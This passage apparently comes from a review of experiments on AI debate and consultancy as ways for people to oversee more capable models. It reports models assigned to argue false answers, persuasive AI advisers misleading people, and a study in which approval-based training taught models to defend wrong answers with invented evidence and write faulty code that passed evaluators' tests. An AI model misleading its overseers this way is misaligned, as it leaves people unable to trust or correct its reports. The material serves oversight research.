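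In the debate, the honest side quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice he stole from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer after the first round but was 99 percent sure of the right one after the third. Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate succeeded where consultancy failed, so it shows how debate can work but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

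### When to stop listening

A judge who kept asking for more could eventually have read most of the story. The researchers included the penalty for extra rounds to prevent this. In full, the judge's score is:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. The best possible score is zero, which she gets if she is completely confident in the correct answer without any extra rounds.

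Suppose a judge is 90 percent sure of one answer, and her confidence is well calibrated. If she stops now, she can expect to score:

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47

She thinks there is a four-in-five chance that another round will make her 95 percent sure, and a one-in-five chance that it will bring her down to 70 percent. By the same formula, her expected score is −0.29 in the first case and −0.88 in the second, for a weighted average of −0.41. The round would raise her expected score by 0.06 before the 0.05 penalty for continuing, so she should continue, but only just. A judge who starts at 50 percent needs to learn more for a round to be worthwhile, enough to leave her at least 63 percent sure of one answer or the other.

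The researchers expected this penalty to be small enough that judges would continue until they were very confident or had stopped learning anything. Judges often stopped sooner, perhaps because reading and answering another round took effort.

The average scores in the table look much worse than the accuracy figures. Only the human debates averaged better than −1, the score for giving both answers equal odds at the start. The penalty explains part of this, and overconfidence explains much of the rest. Someone who is right 74 percent of the time but always claims to be 95 percent sure will average −1.18 before any penalty. The average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy was smaller in human debates (11 points) than in human consultancies (17 points). But even in the debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time.

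### Where judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reread the human sessions in which judges had chosen the wrong answer, roughly 25 in each format, and recorded what had gone wrong. Some sessions had several problems. The honest debater had missed important evidence in 46 percent of the failed debates, and the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52 percent of the failed consultancies.

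The researchers argue from this that debate should work better as advocates become more skilled, and consultancy should work worse. A better honest debater would find the missing passage, and a better dishonest consultant would hide it more effectively. But more skill would also help the dishonest debater, and the researchers acknowledge that their debaters may not have found the best ways to lie. The 46 percent also represents only about 11 debates.

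Judges made avoidable mistakes too. In 38 percent of the failed debates, they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of them, they stopped after a single round or as soon as they changed their minds, so nobody could answer the claim that had persuaded them. Requiring one more round in such cases would be an easy fix.

The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy also calls for some caution. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and some participants joined or left in between. Participants had more practice with debates than with consultancies, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. The researchers also used the same stories, and sometimes the same questions, for several sessions, so the results were not fully independent. When they adjusted for differences between judges,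 the gap was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049).

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues soon found a similar gap with AI advocates in a larger experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their answers best. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions and received no feedback after training. The advocates were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later model than the one Michael and colleagues had used.

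Judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so this comparison is rougher. Judges had also been more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all the team's trial runs that compared the two. In debates, judges who could question the debaters were no more or less accurate than those who only read a finished transcript.

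Judges' mistakes followed the same pattern as before. In 67 percent of failed debates, the honest side chose its quotations badly, and in 74 percent of failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence.

Judges also tended to know when they were likely to be right. In the debates that they only read, judges gave 65 percent of their answers with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those answers were correct. Pooling several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95 and 98 percent. The researchers could not tell whether pooling corrected judges' mistakes or made up for debates in which the honest side had argued badly.

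These advocates probably did better than the earlier GPT-4 because Khan and colleagues had made them more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The second model did this for both sides without being told which answer was correct, so developers could use the same method on questions to which nobody knows the answer.

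Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advocates were, using AI judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, so selecting the most persuasive arguments mainly improved their lies. In consultancy, there was no opposing advocate to expose those lies. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later project that trained models to win debates also found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

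There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker models as advocates, on 32 other questions. Human judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the team's debates with GPT-4 models, which fits the trend. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker models, even though AI judges had found one much more persuasive. People and AI judges may find different arguments persuasive, so arguments selected to convince an AI judge won't necessarily help a person in the same way.

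All the models in these experiments had also been trained to be honest and helpful. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

### What guaranteed quotations contribute

In both experiments, judges could be sure that a marked quotation came from the story. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a debater puts a quotation between special marks, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't, and judges are told not to trust unverified quotations.

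Of the 16 judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations when making a decision. Khan and colleagues also tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately and together, though only with an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest side.

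Without the guarantee, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which her answer was correct, which is the cheap-talk problem again. (A set of debates about detective stories did without this guarantee.)

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Pashkov does say that he favors disturbances near the United States, and a judge who sees only that line will draw the wrong conclusion. Consultants had to use genuine quotations too, and still fooled many judges. The judge needs both a guarantee that the evidence is real and an opponent who will show her what the other side left out, as with the soil reports in the clean-up dispute.

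The guarantee also depends on having a text to quote from. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields could use trusted sources, simulations or experimental data instead. They add that a model may know things it can't easily cite.

### Finding evidence or judging it

Debate may have helped in these experiments because an advocate showed the judge the decisive passage, which she could then read about as well as anyone else. If so, debate helped judges find evidence, and the experiments don't show that it helps people assess arguments they couldn't otherwise follow.

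In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though they saw less of the story. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than debaters did, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent in debates. Debate worked better because competing advocates chose more useful passages.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early experiment by Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems disagreed about which number a picture showed and took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model that acted as judge. After six turns, the judge named the right number 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when it saw random pixels. The judge had hardly any argument to assess, so nearly all of the gain must have come from which pixels were revealed.

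If debate helps judges mainly by retrieving evidence, it should lose its advantage when the judge can see the text. The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues suggest that it does, since judges who could skim the story benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. However, those debates were shorter and the judges couldn't ask questions, which could also explain the result.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared more directly how well AI judges did with a debate, with the article, and with neither. On three sets of questions about articles, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with neither, but every judge did best when it read the article. The researchers concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

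They also tried questions in mathematics, science and logic in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but a better test is to compare it with the judge's unaided answers. By that test, the two judges that were weaker than the debaters, but still competent, gained little or nothing. Khan and colleagues had found no gain on general-knowledge questions when Claude 2, an older model, judged debates between stronger models, and suspected that weaker judges were not good enough at weighing the arguments.

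These judges were AI models from 2023 and 2024, and people might have done better. The objection also doesn't make debate useless. An auditor who could understand any of a company's million emails, but can't read them all, would benefit from two opposing advocates who each pick out the ones that matter. Judges in the story debates also had to do some interpreting. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a sentence or two of the story might have settled, and the judge of the debate about Pashkov had to decide which of two genuine quotations revealed his motive.

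Still, the evidence supports debate mainly as a way to help judges who lack information the debaters have. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret the earlier studies similarly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their own tests on code and logic puzzles, where nothing was hidden from the judge, an AI critic helped the AI judge in only three of five pairings of models. Geoffrey Irving asked in Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the story experiments, they know what happens in the story. A judge could learn that by reading the story for an hour, but a non-programmer could not learn to program by spending an hour with the code puzzle.

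## AI debate experiments in which the judge lacks knowledge or holds a false belief

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about a story they had never read. Someone overseeing a more capable AI system may start with a wrong opinion, and may lack the system's skill rather than its information. A few experiments have put people in this more realistic position by asking them to judge questions about COVID-19, little-known technologies, law, surgery or computer code. No advocate could settle these questions by quoting a hidden story.

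### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 with strong opinions as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges had to say whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers chose 121 such claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. A judge can't tell whether these claims are true from a general outlook alone. Someone who believes in masks, for instance, might wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks.

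The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They argued for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The advocates could cite web pages that the judge couldn't open, including misinformation that supported the false side, so they still had some information that the judge lacked.

| Percent correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
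|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract is the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gap was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, and this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

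According to the published figures, judges were right 84 percent of the time with an honest consultant and 37 percent with a dishonest one. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer 61 percent of the time when a dishonest consultant argued against it, and skeptics did so 39 percent of the time. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also resist a lone adviser, but the skeptics accepted true corrections nearly as often as mainstream judges did.

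Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.27 to 0.34, while debate improved it from 0.27 to 0.23. Always answering "50 percent" gives a score of 0.25.

The experiment's main weakness is that Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. All 68 judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also had more practice. They started out only slightly more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. These differences may explain part of the ten-point gap.

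### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate or consultancy, so practice could not affect the results. They chose ten developments that the public may not know about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each, they wrote one true and one false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that fit those beliefs.

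Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for instance, will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false answer in the debate was that the government funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the dishonest side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

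Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4o, and each wrote three short speeches. The judges were English speakers recruited online, who agreed not to look anything up. The study collected 507 human decisions. The main results are in the table.

| Condition | People | Percent correct before | Percent correct after debate or consultancy | Percent correct after discussion |
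|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But the starting point was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges held the false general belief. In the debate group, only 20 percent of those judges began with the right specific answer. A group that starts below 50 percent can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. The final level is also modest, since 92 people flipping coins would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time.

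The two discussion groups provide better evidence because they also read a debate and answered again before talking. Adding them to the first group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. This gain is smaller, but it starts from roughly the level of guessing and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether debate beats consultancy is less clear. A significant gain in one condition and none in the other does not mean the two differ significantly. Carro and colleagues compare the two kinds of debate, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. In a rough test based on the published counts, final accuracy differed by nine points, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). The average changes differed by 19 points (p ≈ 0.03), but the debate group had more wrong answers to correct. The researchers also ran the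 conditions as separate surveys and paid debate judges almost 50% more per hour, which could have affected how hard they tried.

A fairer comparison separates people by their first answer. The figures below come from the counts and percentages in both papers.

| | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Science: wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Science: right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
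| COVID-19: wrong at first, then right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| COVID-19: right at first, then wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both experiments, debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did, but far fewer judges abandoned a right answer after a debate. Having a second advocate seems to have protected them from being misled, which matters if the adviser may be lying. But judges who held the false general belief were still right only 44 percent of the time after a debate.

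Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people asked about a different claim on the same topic did as well afterwards as those asked about the claim debated. However, the people asked about a different claim were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, and they could have done anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better than the other group. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them. One belief they treated as false, that nobody has yet 3D-printed a human organ, may be true depending on what counts as an organ.

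### Votes, discussion and confidence

Several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, whose members never met, and counted each group's majority answer. Majorities were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any human condition.

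Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, then:

chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

If each judge has a 59 percent chance of being right, the average after a debate, the majority should be right about 63 percent of the time, which is what the researchers found. The majority should be right only 43 percent of the time if each judge's chance is 45 percent. Voting amplifies the judges' existing lean, as the theory of juries predicts, so it would reduce accuracy on questions where a debate leaves most people believing the liar.

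Groups of two to four people chatted online for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy barely changed after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent. Other people talked instead with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy improved by three points, which could be chance, and they also became more confident. Deliberating had made mock jurors in the PCB case better at telling two experts apart, but they had a whole trial to discuss, while these groups had only a few hundred words of argument.

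Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In the groups for which Carro and colleagues report this, 61 percent of all answers were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with at least 75 percent confidence. Raising the threshold to 85 percent confidence barely improved accuracy and left only 28 percent of the answers. If an overseer acted only on the confident answers and sent the rest elsewhere, about a quarter of the answers she acted on would still be wrong. Equally confident judges in the story debates run by Khan and colleagues were wrong far less often.

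### The same debates before model judges

Both teams also tried AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, religion and COVID-19 opinions and told it to judge as that person. After debates, these model judges were right 78.5 percent of the time if the debaters knew the description and 77.3 percent if they didn't, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a description.

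Rahman and colleagues see promise in such judges for supervising advanced AI. But the descriptions didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time with a description and 68 percent without one. It was also judging copies of itself on a subject it had probably read a lot about, so there was hardly any knowledge gap between judge and debaters.

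The researchers used only model judges for the climate claims. A correct consultant raised the judges' accuracy and an incorrect one lowered it sharply, while debate gave steadier results. About 80 percent of the 184 claims were true, so a judge who accepted every claim would have scored about that much.

Carro and colleagues tested eight models, first with no assigned belief and then after telling them to hold either the true or the false general belief. An asterisk marks a significant change.

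| Model judge | No assigned belief: percent correct before and after debate | Assigned belief: percent correct before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93, 96 | 53, 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92, 91 | 50, 60* |
| GPT-4o | 86, 85 | 54, 61* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85, 79 | 52, 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85, 90* | 52, 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74, 63 | 53, 51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72, 48* | 44, 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68, 59 | 63, 44* |

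Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not weaker models. The contrast is real, but the larger models mostly knew the answers already and ended up far more accurate than the people, so they had little to learn from a debate. Assigning the models a belief doesn't really fix this, because the researchers told them both to answer from that point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept defending a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

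The small models also tended to pick the side they read first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83 percent of the time when it read the true side first and 42 percent when it read that side second.

Discussion among model judges improved accuracy only when the judges differed from one another. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When the copies didn't have to agree, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from several models and given different personas.

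### Trusting a model that is usually right

In these experiments, a coin flip decided whether a lone consultant told the truth. A real overseer will often know what answer the model gives and that the model is usually right. She may then be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers in Britain. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each of two answers. Then they read the answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up to check its answer.

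People with the suggestions were right 73 percent of the time and people without them 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so even after their research, both groups did about as well as if they had accepted all of its answers. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39 percent of those suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the right answer.

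Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If an answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five, then finding nothing wrong raises that chance to 79 percent. A careful person would therefore become slightly more confident in most of the wrong answers too. Participants also ended up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research gave them some useful information.

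In a smaller experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5, an older model, before answering. They were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75 percent). Others who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time. This was a very limited form of debate, since neither side responded to the other.

These results look much worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of that experiment and found that, on the exam questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6), and did best when they sent none. Cross-examining the model therefore may not explain the good result. Participants could have answered the questions they knew and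 accepted the model's answers to the rest.

This strategy could easily produce such a score. People working alone got 57 percent, which is what someone would get by knowing 43 percent of the answers and guessing among four options on the rest. If that person instead accepted the model's answers on the rest, and 66 percent of those were right, the score would be 80 percent. The participants scored 75. As models improve, this strategy becomes simply believing them. The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, though, because people probably ask more about hard questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the timed reading questions, where participants could look up what the model told them.

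They recommend comparing new methods with "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. The COVID-19 results show why open consultancy is hard to beat. At the accuracy rates above, judges would do better with a lone consultant than with a debate if the consultant was honest more than about 70 percent of the time. But open consultancy doesn't protect against a model that has been honest so far and lies when it matters.

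Keeping the model's answer from the judge may not remove the bias either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, points out that judges can often guess what the model would say. For example, someone deciding whether a model is safe will expect it to claim that it is, and may lean towards believing that claim before the debate starts.

### Non-programmers and code

The New York University pilots tested the largest skill gap. Five people with no programming experience judged code puzzles like the one in the first section, and they could use a search engine. All five had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

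In the first, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the advocate and fairly easy code, judges were right in eight of the ten debates and all ten consultancies. Both mistakes were on the earlier puzzle whose answer is 222 rather than 22. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder code, they were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

These numbers are too small to compare debate with consultancy, and the researchers did not treat them as evidence against debate. They had included consultancy partly to check the experiment. If a dishonest consultant can't fool a non-programmer, the consultant isn't exploiting the skill gap, and the experiment doesn't resemble the problem of overseeing a much more capable system.

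The 2024 models failed this check because they were bad at lying. In one question, a piece of code counted the sentences starting with the word "I" in the input "Hello world". The consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer, 1 instead of 0, talked about a "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". Another claimed that 14 is less than 5. Some debaters admitted that their own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. It was more willing to defend a wrong answer on harder questions, but the honest side also made mistakes on those, and the researchers dropped the project.

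### What a valid test would need

A new test would need advocates who can lie well, and today's models probably can. Claude Opus 4.5 kept to its assigned story in the science debates, and its consultancies led 44 percent of the people who had a right answer to abandon it. *When does debate help a weak judge* describes 2026 debates about code and logic between current models, but AI models judged them. Researchers would still have to show that a lone dishonest consultant often fools non-programmers on the code puzzles. If safety training makes a model lie less convincingly, they might need a version without that training, or one trained to mislead. The honest advocate must also reliably identify the right answer, or the judge may reject its argument for good reason.

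Judges should answer each question before hearing any argument, and researchers should randomly assign them to a debate or a consultancy. Experts should check the answers. The test would also have to be much larger than those so far. If each person judges one question, researchers need about 385 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent accuracy, whereas Carro and colleagues had 92 in one condition and 80 in the other.

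The non-programmer judges in the pilots searched fewer than two times per debate on average, and sometimes searched only for a variable name, which means nothing outside that piece of code. A reader of the write-up suggested that judges ask both advocates what to search for. In the base-3 puzzle, the honest advocate could then send the judge to a page showing that "-=" subtracts, and her opponent would have to explain that page away.

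## Experiments on rhetoric and persuasive AI advisers

An honest advocate could show a non-programmer exactly where to look and still lose to an opponent who argues better. Some experiments have tested how much rhetoric matters by making one side of a debate more persuasive. Others have had the judge interact with a persuasive AI system without an opposing advocate.

### One side with better rhetoric

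In the experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

The researchers produced an ordinary debate for each of four stories, then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using anchoring (repeatedly returning to a fact from the opening), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewritten side was truthful in some debates and dishonest in others, which let the researchers separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

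Rewriting a side's speeches moved judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Of all judges, 59 percent chose the side whose speeches were rewritten. The 62 percent given earlier covers only judges who explained their choice. If the two sides' speeches were rewritten equally often, the published figures imply that judges were right about 60 percent of the time when the truthful side's speeches were rewritten and 43 percent when the dishonest side's were.

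The researchers had selected debates that were likely to show an effect. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Typical jargon or padding might therefore matter less than it did in this experiment. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever persuades judges, probably much more thoroughly.

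The extra text also included a second relevant reason, with supporting facts. This technique had the largest estimated effect, and a judge who hears more evidence from one side has some reason to favour that side.

These results don't contradict the earlier finding that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because Khan and colleagues improved both sides in the same way. Training might teach both debaters the same tricks, but none of these experiments tested whether the effects would then cancel out.

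### Why judges did no better than guessing

Judges were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent in the human debates about hidden stories. Accuracy was just as low in the ordinary debates, so the rhetoric can't explain the gap.

A more likely reason is that the puzzles have less certain answers than the questions about hidden stories, on which unhurried readers had agreed. The detective stories came from a puzzle website where readers vote on who is guilty, and the researchers chose the innocent suspect whose "guilty" votes most exceeded their "innocent" votes, or came closest to doing so. In a story about a stolen necklace, 1,040 readers accused the culprit and 913 accused the chosen innocent suspect. Averaged over the four stories, about 70 percent of the readers who accused one of these two suspects picked the culprit, even though they had read the whole story. In another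 story, the official solution clears a train porter partly because a master criminal would never forget a passenger's name, and a judge could reasonably disagree with that.

Judges also got less help from the format. They couldn't ask questions, request another round or rely on guaranteed quotations. The debaters followed a fixed plan with facts chosen in advance, so the truthful side couldn't look for the passage that best answered its opponent. Judges were paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for a right answer. Each saw one practice case and one real debate, which gave them much less practice than the judges in the story experiments had.

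### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the gap was wider, at 75 and 32 percent, though only 72 people judged those.

This looks like a large advantage for the first speaker, but the researchers never reversed the order within a story. The truthful side always went first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in the other two. Perhaps the truthful side had a stronger case in the first pair. The website votes offer some evidence against this, since readers of the full stories found the second pair no harder. But with only four stories, the gap could still come from how well the models argued each case. Having different judges read the same debate in each order would show whether the order caused the gap.

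Few judges recognised the rhetoric. Asked afterwards, 55 percent of those who had read a rewritten debate reported bias, but so did 49 percent of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30 percent identified the rewritten side, and only 11 percent identified the technique. Those who identified the side were less likely to have chosen it (48 percent, compared with 63 percent). They may have recognised the rhetoric, or they may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate about the culprit. Familiarity with the technique didn't help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

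Judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for other judges who explained their reasoning. Nearly all of this difference comes from the necklace story, where the culprit's heels would have left dents in the carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

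How the researchers classified explanations may also have contributed. They counted the heel marks as physical evidence, but counted many judges who mentioned the rival's large pockets as reasoning about opportunity. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence would therefore help only if that evidence pointed to the truth.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a lone model's wrong answers more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described in the first section, and did not tell the models to deceive anyone.

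The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long texts or to write code. For the questions, the training signal imitated either judgments collected by Khan and colleagues or preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots. For the code, it rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on similar tests. People then judged the models' answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per question and could read the text, or ten minutes per program and could run the code.

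| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training (percent) | Evaluators' overall accuracy, before and after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: earlier judges' decisions | 41, 65 | 57, 42 |
| Questions: chatbot preferences | 47, 70 | 59, 52 |
| Code: two simple tests | 30, 48 | 69, 54 |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on answers from the trained models as on earlier answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

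When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed training signal was responsible. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, so the code result shows that even people with relevant skills can be fooled when time is short. But only ten people judged the code, and the models were much weaker than today's. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach models to mislead, but it doesn't measure how often current training does so.

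### Paid persuaders and AI persuaders

Many studies of AI persuasion measure only whether people change their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, measured changes in beliefs and behaviour in experiments with 10,101 participants. We can't tell from such changes whether people ended up closer to the truth.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

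| Quiz takers' accuracy (percent) | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| With a paid person | 78.0 | 62.4 |

Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Claude raised their accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, but lowered it about twice as much as they did when arguing for a wrong one. Averaged over both kinds of question, neither Claude nor the human persuaders made quiz takers more accurate than they were alone. At these rates, talking to Claude would improve a quiz taker's accuracy only if Claude argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time.

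Claude's advantage over people shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often. So people can learn to distrust an adviser by catching it arguing against something they know. An overseer who knows little about the subject would have fewer chances to catch it.

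Claude also wrote about five times as many words as people did and used more absolute terms such as "completely". Liu and colleagues think this apparent certainty may partly explain its success, but they did not run an experiment that varied the wording.

### An adviser who is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and did about as well as if they had guessed. They then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

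When nobody told participants the right answers, an adviser who had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an adviser who had always been right. Participants had little confidence in their answers to these final questions, so the researchers ran a harder test with 420 students, in which the adviser tried to talk each student out of the right answer they were most sure of. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a line stating the adviser's answer.

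| Adviser's record over the first four questions | Gave up the right answer after a conversation (percent) | Gave it up after a one-line answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67 | 25 |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21 | 6 |
| Always right, no feedback | 38 | 19 |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48 | 16 |

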